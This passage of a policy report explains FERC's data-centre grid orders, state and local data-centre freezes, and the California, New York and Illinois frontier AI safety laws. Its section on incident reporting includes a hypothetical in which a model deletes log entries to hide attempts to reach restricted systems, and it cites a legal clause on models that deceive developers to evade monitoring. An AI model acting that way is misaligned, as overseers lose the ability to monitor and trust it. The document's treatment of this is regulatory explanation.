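In each order, FERC preliminarily found that the operator's tariff seemed unjust and unreasonable, and gave the operator and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the tariff or propose a better one. The orders did not change any tariff. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, sets out the reforms FERC had in mind. Operators would finish the study for a large load within 60 to 90 days, and applicants would disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere. Operators would also offer interruptible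 service to data centres that are not beside a power plant, and would study a new plant more quickly if it will serve a large load no more than two substations away.

SPP already did some of this. Since January 2026 it has had a separate study process for large loads and a faster one for generators that serve them. In June FERC also let it offer customers interruptible service for up to seven years while they wait for firm power. FERC's order to SPP therefore listed far fewer faults than the others.

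Wilson and Li gave two main reasons for proceeding operator by operator. The orders are harder for states to challenge in court because they cover only organisations that FERC already regulates, and they leave room for regional differences. California's operator, for instance, does not run a formal application process for transmission service, so a standard national process would fit it badly. New England has had few data-centre proposals, while capacity in the region run by MISO, the Midwest's operator, has grown by 43% a year since 2020.

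White & Case warned that, under this approach, interested groups must follow six cases at once, developers may face different terms in each region, and a court might find that comments on a national proposal are weak evidence against a particular operator's tariff. The orders do not cover regions without a regional operator, including much of the Southeast, although FERC kept the national proceeding open and could still act there. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC had done less than the administration wanted but had kept the operators on a "short leash".

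### Whether FERC may regulate the connection itself

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states but does not mention connecting large customers to high-voltage lines. FERC has historically left regulation of those connections to the states.

Wright argued that connecting a large load is a critical part of transmission service, just like connecting a generator, which FERC has regulated for more than two decades. He also argued that large-load connections directly affect wholesale rates, which FERC must keep just and reasonable. State regulators opposed the expansion of FERC's authority. A data centre is a retail customer, and state regulators make many of the decisions about serving it, including its rates.

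There are reasonable arguments for and against letting the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulate how data centres connect to the grid. A 500-megawatt data centre can affect the interstate grid as much as a large power plant does, so it seems odd for federal rules to cover only the plant. But nearly every big factory also affects the grid, and if that were enough to give FERC control of its connection, states would have little authority left over large customers. The Supreme Court has tried to prevent that result by limiting FERC to practices that directly affect wholesale rates.

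In June FERC took a position between the two. It claimed exclusive authority over the study that determines which upgrades a large load requires, because the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. It said states would continue to regulate retail sales, decide which companies may make them, and control the siting and construction of data centres. States also keep authority over power plants. FERC expressly deferred the rest of the question.

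Lawyers have read FERC's orders differently. White & Case wrote that FERC declined to assert any new jurisdiction over load connections, while Wilson and Li called the orders FERC's clearest statement of authority over them. The disagreement is partly a matter of wording, because FERC now claims authority over the study and the transmission service, which together determine how soon most large data centres can get full power, but not a general power to approve connections. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped that this restraint would reassure the states, and invited them to object if it did not. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use more of its authority "if our hand is forced".

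A ruling against PJM in October 2026 suggests that FERC takes the limits on its authority seriously. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), PJM had proposed to let new data centres connect without bringing new generation if they accepted being cut off first when power ran short. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that on 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. FERC had itself asked for interruptible service in June, but it may have objected to the plan because PJM would have imposed interruptions on retail customers who did not bring their own supply, whereas the June orders describe customers who are willing to limit their use.

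The decision left the states largely in charge of cutting off power to data centres. That protects state authority but removes one possible way to connect quickly. A developer in PJM may now have to work out with each state and utility what happens in a shortage.

### What the operators proposed

The operators' answers were due on 17 August 2026. PJM and its transmission owners asked for more time to consult their members and draft new rules. On 14 August FERC (2026) gave them 90 more days, moving the deadline to 16 November, with replies due a month later.

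Operators may change their tariffs themselves under a different section of the Federal Power Act, and FERC strongly encouraged them to. If an operator files its own proposal, FERC generally has to accept or reject it, and can approve one it would not have written. If FERC proves the existing tariff unjust, it can write the replacement itself. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed.

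Major grid operators filed with FERC on 16 November, five of them with their own sets of reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and making costs more transparent.

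PJM's proposed one-year review is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days that FERC wanted for a large-load study, but it would also cover new power plants. Studying the two together could avoid upgrades that are unnecessary when a plant and a large load are close to each other. FERC normally rules on such proposals within about 60 days, which would mean mid-January 2027, but it can ask for more information and take longer. Even a prompt approval would shorten only the paperwork, because utilities would still have to build the upgrades.

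### Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with few links to other states. Wholesale sales within it are not interstate commerce under the Federal Power Act, so FERC does not regulate them, and none of the June orders went to ERCOT. OpenAI's campus in Abilene and the Vantage sites in San Antonio are on the ERCOT grid.

ERCOT lets generators connect relatively quickly and limits their output when lines are congested, an approach known as "connect and manage". PJM's members considered a version of it for data centres. In 2025 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose duplicate requests in the state. Large loads that connect after 2025 must also be ready to have their power cut in a grid emergency, and a data centre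 needs the state's approval to locate beside an existing power plant.

Texas can do all this in one law because it controls both its wholesale market and its retail rules. In October FERC told PJM that a broadly similar arrangement, in which customers get a connection in exchange for agreeing to be cut off first, intruded on state authority. Texas does not face that problem, but its developers still need the state to build enough power lines.

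### Household bills and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Data centres can raise household bills when utilities spread the cost of network upgrades across all customers. They can also use up spare generation, which raises the price everyone pays to keep power plants available.

FERC's June orders deal mainly with the upgrades. They call for a standard agreement in which the customer taking transmission service commits to a minimum payment, backed by credit, so that other customers do not have to pay if the data centre never opens or uses less power than expected. FERC had already approved similar agreements: one between Amazon and the Pennsylvania utility PECO in November 2025, and five between data-centre developers and Commonwealth Edison, which serves northern Illinois, in March 2026, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*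 (2026).

However, the customer taking transmission service is usually the utility, and a state commission still decides whether the utility recovers the money from the data centre alone or from all its retail customers. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that "free riding" by data centres was not an option, but White & Case noted that the states still hold the main tools for preventing it. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the June order to PJM failed to address who should pay for network upgrades, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). Wright's proposal to charge large loads for 100% of their upgrades would have better protected households from these costs, but it would have needed a broader claim of federal power.

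The cost of generation has been harder to deal with. In January 2026 the administration and the governors of PJM's states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants, with prices fixed for 15 years, and to shield existing customers from the cost. The trade group Advanced Energy United called the request unprecedented. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, PJM planned to start taking offers on 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns over who would pay, and PJM postponed it.

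The delay may have saved customers money. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800 (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). If PJM had bought the original amount at a price fixed for 15 years, someone would have had to pay for up to about eleven times as much capacity as needed under the new forecasts. The revision is also a reason to be cautious about the larger forecasts used to justify urgent federal action.

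The White House has also asked companies to sign its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI did so on 4 March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power generation their data centres need, and to pay for the network upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the power set aside for them whether or not they use it. Other commitments cover local hiring and making backup generators available to the grid in shortages. Anthropic was not among the signatories.

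The pledge is voluntary and sets no penalties, and a household whose bill rises cannot sue a company for breaking it. Its promises could become enforceable if utilities write them into contracts or state commissions put them into the rates for large customers. Signatories would find it awkward to oppose terms they had already accepted in public, which may be the pledge's main practical value.

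## State and local limits on data centres, and whether Washington can override them

A developer with a quick air permit and a place in the grid queue still needs state and local permission to build. In 2026 New York became the first state to pause new data centres, and by one count about 300 cities and counties had freezes by September. President Trump objected to New York's freeze, but existing law gives him little power to override it.

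### New York's freeze

In Executive Order 62, signed on 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to put on hold all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's guide *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Discretionary permits are those that officials may refuse after weighing a project's merits. Applications the department had found complete before 14 July can proceed. Facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

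The 140-megawatt site in the earlier example would be well over the threshold. A site of 49 megawatts, enough for about 35,000 chips, would avoid the freeze, and Davis Polk suggested that clients consider shrinking their projects to get under the threshold. Splitting a campus into neighbouring halves would not work, because the order counts facilities on adjoining sites together. A frontier developer might argue that training models is research, but the order's examples of research are quantum computing, biomedical research and academic work, so relying on that argument would be risky for a multi-billion-dollar project.

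The order does not restrict local permits or the routine state approvals, such as registrations, that officials grant to any applicant who meets the criteria. A large data centre that needed only these could still go ahead.

The freeze lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes an environmental study of the whole industry, covering power demand, water, air quality and noise. Kosek and Lee's *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026), from the law firm Anderson Kill, describes a pause of up to one year, and Hochul also spoke of about a year. But Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order contains no fixed deadline. If the study runs late, the freeze continues without a new decision by the governor.

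Hochul's reasons were mostly about water, electricity and money. By May 2026, developers had asked the state's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts for data centres, according to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*. That would supply about 85 sites of 140 megawatts each, although some of the requests may be speculative. The order therefore also tells officials to consider a fund that would make data centres pay for grid improvements in advance, and an insurance pool to cover equipment that utilities build for projects that never open.

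The legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June.

| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed, not yet signed |
| Threshold | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What the state stops issuing | Discretionary environmental permits | Any environmental permit, registration or licence |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if the application was complete before 14 July | Exempt if construction begins by the day the bill takes effect |
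| Length | Until the study is complete | One year from the governor's signature |

The bill also covers registrations, which would close the route through routine approvals, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. If Hochul signed it in December 2026, it would run until December 2027, probably outlasting her own order. *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that her staff told Axios an order was faster and the bill needed more negotiation. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, supported Hochul's approach at the time. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) covered a rally over the bill on 2 December, where Gonzalez spoke.

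### Other states

Maine almost acted first. Its legislature passed a freeze until November 2027 on data centres larger than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026, according to NTD's *Maine Governor Vetoes Landmark Legislation to Temporarily Ban Data Centers* (2026). Mills supported a freeze in principle but objected that the bill did not exempt a project with strong support from its host community, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

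Governors elsewhere have chosen milder measures. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order restricting data-centre development after his own proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). In September, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, ordered a standard review process for data centres, a task force and a public dashboard, but did not pause reviews (CBS News, *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*).

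Arizona has instead paused new sales-tax breaks for data centres for three years, under a measure its governor, Katie Hobbs, signed in June. At the state's 5.6% rate, a developer without the break would owe about $170 million in tax on $3 billion of chips, if the break would have covered them. A developer loses about the same amount when those chips sit idle for three and a half months. The pause might therefore lead a company to choose another state, but a company in a hurry might pay the tax to get a site that is ready sooner.

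At least 15 states had considered a statewide freeze by 29 July, according to a count by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, cited by S&P Global. Few had gone further. Aton (2026) wrote in *Coming to a county near you* that state politicians were wary of following New York and that local officials were acting before them.

### Local freezes

Estimates of the number of local freezes vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 in July. In August the National League of Cities, which represents local governments, listed at least 76 places that had tried to pass a freeze or a permanent ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings, counted 270 cities and counties that had adopted a freeze between January and early September and another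 25 that had extended one, according to Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026).

GatherGov's count probably includes some errors, because GatherGov used an AI model to classify the meeting records. The company also sells this kind of monitoring to developers. But a national total of 54 is almost certainly too low, because researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40 local freezes in Georgia alone. Even GatherGov's figure is only about 3% of the more than 9,000 cities and counties it follows. That share understates the effect on developers, because councils often act after a company has proposed a site.

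Most freezes last between six and 18 months. Social Circle, Georgia, let its freeze lapse after passing data-centre rules, which is how planners expect a freeze to work. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day freeze that does not affect existing projects. DeKalb County, Georgia, has extended its freeze to March 2027. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that freezes help only if officials use the time to gather data and make more information public.

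Some places have banned data centres permanently. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another public vote can undo it. The council of San Marcos, Texas, voted four to three to exclude data centres from every zoning district.

Developers have begun to sue, arguing that officials exceeded their authority or violated due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Olive Branch, Mississippi, dropped its freeze soon after a developer sued, and Hill County, Texas, did the same when it faced a $100 million claim. These retreats are weak evidence about whether the freezes were legal, because a small local government may give way when it cannot afford to risk losing. New York State has the money to litigate for much longer.

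### Public opinion and the November elections

Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% of all adults who were strongly opposed, while 27% favoured it. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby, according to Fortune (2026). People tend to oppose large projects near their homes, so the comparison with nuclear power is more informative than the 71% alone. Ipsos polling that Adhikari cited suggests that opposition rose from about half of Americans in late 2025 to roughly 70% within months.

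Candidates used the issue in the November elections. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling his opponent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers", according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Husted had supported tax breaks for them as lieutenant governor. In August, the Associated Press reported that opposition to data centres had transformed the campaign (Levy, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, 2026). Both accounts came out before the vote, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. It is unclear how many votes data centres changed.

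### Trump's response

The day after Hochul signed her order, Trump called it a "terrible decision" on social media, described data centres as "liquid gold" and demanded that New York reverse it immediately. Hochul replied within hours that New Yorkers deserved more than scraps (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Trump also said her motives were political (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*).

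In August he tried to persuade mayors and governors to accept big data centres, saying that in their place he "would absolutely want" one. By early December there was no public sign of a federal order, lawsuit or bill aimed at New York's freeze. The Justice Department had backed xAI in court against private plaintiffs, but in New York its opponent would be the state.

Two bills in Congress would do the opposite of what Trump wants. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced matching proposals for a national freeze on data centres until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

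### Whether existing federal powers reach a private site

The Supreme Court upheld local zoning in 1926, and states and their local governments have controlled most land use since. *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Trump already has the legal tools to override state and local bans and needs only to use them. The main candidates are federal land, emergency powers, FERC, environmental law and the courts. The important question for each is whether it would let a company build on private land that a state or county has closed to data centres.

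The July 2025 permitting order envisages leasing federal land to developers. This would not help data centres on private land, and those on federal land may still be subject to New York's freeze. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that the state could not zone federal land but allowed it to impose environmental conditions, and New York is withholding environmental permits. A developer would have a stronger case on a military base where the state has given up its jurisdiction.

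Emergency powers may not override local zoning either. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents direct industrial production, for example by making companies fill military orders first. A president might use that power to get a data centre its transformers sooner. But the act does not mention local zoning, and the Supreme Court's 1952 steel-mill decision suggests that judges would hesitate to infer a power to override zoning rules.

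FERC can speed up a data centre's electricity supply but has left siting to the states. Congress has given FERC limited power to approve some transmission lines over a state's objection, but no such power over the data centres those lines supply.

Federal environmental law looks more promising, because a company may need federal environmental permits even to build on private land. The Clean Air Act gives regulators one year to decide on a complete permit application for a major source of air pollution in an area with clean air. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that takes more than a year to certify a project needing a federal wetlands permit can lose its right to refuse certification. EPA also supervises New York's air-permit programme and could object if the state stopped running it properly.

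However, New York paused only applications it had not yet found complete, so the Clean Air Act's one-year limit may not have started to run. The Clean Water Act's limit helps only projects that need a federal permit. If the freeze lasts about a year, as Hochul expects, both limits would take effect around when it ends. Neither would help a developer if county zoning barred data centres on its site.

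A court could strike down a freeze on private land, but a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause looks weak. New York treats local and out-of-state developers alike, and a company that cannot build there can build in another state. Owners might do better by arguing that the state has in effect taken their property. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle owners to compensation, but added that a freeze of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. New York's lack of a deadline could therefore become a legal weakness. But an owner who won on this ground would usually receive money and might still not get a permit.

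### What Congress could do

Congress could override state and local siting decisions through its power over interstate commerce. It could model such a law on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which leaves decisions about mobile-phone masts to local governments but bars them from blocking service altogether and requires them to decide within a reasonable time. A similar law for data centres would apply on private land. Congress could not order New York's officials to issue permits, but it could let developers build without those permits.

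The White House has not asked for a law overriding state freezes on data centres. Trump's December 2025 order told his advisers to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure out of their preemption bill, except for generally applicable permitting reforms. That exception presumably covers changes for many kinds of project, such as a deadline for all environmental permits. A law aimed specifically at data-centre freezes would not qualify. The restriction applies only to the advisers' draft and does not bind Congress or the Justice Department's lawyers, but it keeps data-centre siting out of the administration's main campaign against state AI laws.

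Politics may help to explain this restraint. In 2024 Trump won Georgia, North Carolina, Florida and Wisconsin, the four states where GatherGov found the most places formally considering or adopting a freeze. An override would anger many of his voters. Some free-market advocates also prefer local control. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Route Fifty that local communities are best placed to judge the trade-offs, although she opposed singling out data centres for special treatment.

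States can override cities and counties much more easily than Washington can, because cities and counties get their zoning power from the state. After San Marcos passed its ban, Texas legislators moved to limit such bans in industrial zones, and a state senator asked the attorney general whether counties may restrict data centres at all. But state legislators answer to the same voters as local councils. *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, noted that state preemption had worked for housing but was unlikely to work for something as unpopular as data centres.

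## What state laws require of frontier developers

Three states have passed laws regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. None of them makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve a model.

Colorado's AI law often comes up in the same debate, but it differs in that it concerns discrimination by AI systems. Levy (2026) reported in June, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that state legislators had stepped back from broad measures on bias after governors vetoed or derailed them, and were returning with narrower bills.

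### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first took a much stricter approach in SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to set up safety programmes before training began, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state, foreign and voluntary rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included the shutdown requirement.

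AI companies strongly opposed SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by Kiowa County Press, he objected to applying "stringent standards" to even the basic functions of large systems and warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

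Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Like the earlier bill, SB 53 applies only above a size threshold, so it does not address his objection about smaller models. Its lighter duties are probably a better explanation for why he signed it.

### What SB 53 requires

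The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the 10^26-operation threshold for frontier models, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that this threshold can miss capable models trained more efficiently. Under the law, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

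A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what protections it then applies. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), incident response, and the risks of models used only internally.

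The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

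California specifies the topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company set the standards. Gluck noted in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires any particular test. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, which gives it a reason to make few or vague promises. Publication gives it a reason to promise more, because researchers, journalists and rivals can compare companies' frameworks. A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

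When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

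Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

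Only the deception clause can apply before harm has occurred. The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law forbids developers to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their reports. These rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

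California's general whistleblower law protects employees outside the safety team who report a violation of SB 53. But those who warn of a danger that breaks no rule may have no protection, and companies write many of the relevant rules themselves.

A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, leaving $3 billion of chips idle for 14 hours costs a developer about the same amount. Penalties could still add up over many violations, and a state lawsuit would embarrass the company. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

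Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. In Southaven, private plaintiffs could sue xAI after the state regulator declined to require a permit. Under SB 53, private plaintiffs cannot sue if the attorney general decides not to act, although employees can sue over retaliation.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The two laws now define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk the same way, except that New York's exempts academic research at universities and requires the model to have some connection to the state.

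The largest addition is a register. According to Gluck, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with New York's Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company's owners and gives contact details. The company must renew it every two years and help pay for the programme. The filing covers who owns the company, not whether its models are safe, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. The department can also write rules under the act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

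Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Pritzker complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

Illinois is the first state to require audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explained in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check that it is complying with the act. CSIS found that New York removed a similar clause after fierce opposition, and that California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later took it out. An auditor can show that a company has not followed its own framework, but a company that faithfully follows a weak framework might well pass.

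It is also unclear whether there will be enough qualified auditors. The draft of SB 53 that included audits delayed them until 2030 to give a new industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the act (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
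|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits and some other duties from 2028 |
| Who has the most duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report with each new frontier model | The same | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
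| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York date comes from AI Law Tracker. In Illinois, the framework requirement takes effect in the later phase, along with the audits, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). So SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force during 2026.

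### One incident under three laws

Suppose it is March 2028 and all three laws are fully in force. A large developer uses a new frontier model to write code for its staff in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. On Monday 6 March, engineers notice gaps in the logs that record the model's actions. By 9am on Wednesday they have good evidence that the model deleted entries to hide attempts to reach restricted systems. Nobody was testing the model for this behaviour. Nobody has been hurt, but the company's risk team concludes that the behaviour materially raises the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack.

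The deception clause makes this a critical safety incident in California and New York, and Illinois follows their definitions closely. The reports are due as follows:

- New York: the company has 72 hours from when it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. It must report to the Department of Financial Services by 9am on Saturday 11 March.
- Illinois: the company also has 72 hours, so the report is due the same Saturday if the clock starts at the same moment. Illinois Senate GOP (2026), the state senate's Republican caucus, explained that it goes to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the attorney general.
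- California: the company has 15 days from discovery, so its report must reach the Office of Emergency Services by Thursday 23 March.

So the company owes three reports to four offices. This adds little paperwork, because the company could write one account by Saturday and adapt it for each state. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

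It is hard to judge whether the model's behaviour "materially" increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, using its own evidence and under time pressure. If it had decided that the model was merely clearing up old files, it would not have had to report to anyone. It might also have no obligations to New York if it had used the model only in San Francisco, because the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

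California and New York would require the company to alert an appropriate authority sooner, within 24 hours, if lives were in immediate danger, for instance if the model had interfered with hospital equipment. Illinois probably has a similar requirement, since its act closely follows theirs.

Californians might never learn which company was involved, because the state exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will release only anonymised totals. In Illinois, the next annual audit should check whether the company followed its own incident procedure. If the company had not reported the incident to anyone, it could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation.

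### A common template or a patchwork

Levi and colleagues, at the law firm Skadden, wrote that Illinois had added to a "patchwork" of state AI laws, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework".

For frontier developers, Crowell & Moring's description is more accurate. A company can publish the same framework and model reports for all three states, meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, and extend Illinois's audit and California's whistleblower channel to its whole business. No state requires anything that another forbids, so the question the Supreme Court left open in the pork case does not arise.

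SB 53 already contains versions of two provisions that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists as distinctive features of the Illinois act: stronger internal whistleblower reporting and a bar on local AI rules. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. It also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though Illinois goes further by reserving AI regulation in general to the state.

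The patchwork complaint is stronger as a prediction than as a description of the current laws. New York's regulator can write its own rules, so the laws could diverge without any new legislation. Three attorneys general could each interpret the same company's framework differently. More states may pass frontier laws. CSIS examined pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and found that Michigan's would require third-party audits, while Massachusetts's would only make companies disclose whether they used outside evaluators. States have also introduced hundreds of bills on other uses of AI, which together look much more like a patchwork than the three frontier laws do.

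OpenAI has endorsed the common model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, has also given the approach some support. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the shared core of the three laws, and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

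All three laws let a developer satisfy some state duties by meeting a qualifying federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California's SB 53 allows this only for incident reporting, and the federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so the federal government could displace parts of it in particular cases without a new statute.

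States could also reduce duplication among themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would suit New York because its financial regulator receives the reports.

The three laws also resemble rules abroad. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared involve assessing a model's dangers, reducing them, and publishing a safety plan. These include the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the voluntary commitments that 20 leading companies signed in Seoul in 2024. The EU regime is broader because it applies to models trained with less computing power, lets regulators designate smaller models for coverage, and covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of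 rights. A company that sells in Europe may therefore already do much of what the American laws require.

CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This makes the enacted laws cheap to comply with. It also suggests that the laws have changed the conduct of the most careful developers less than that of developers that would otherwise have published little. California's legislators had the second group in mind. The act's findings state that the major companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient.

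### The record since SB 53 took effect

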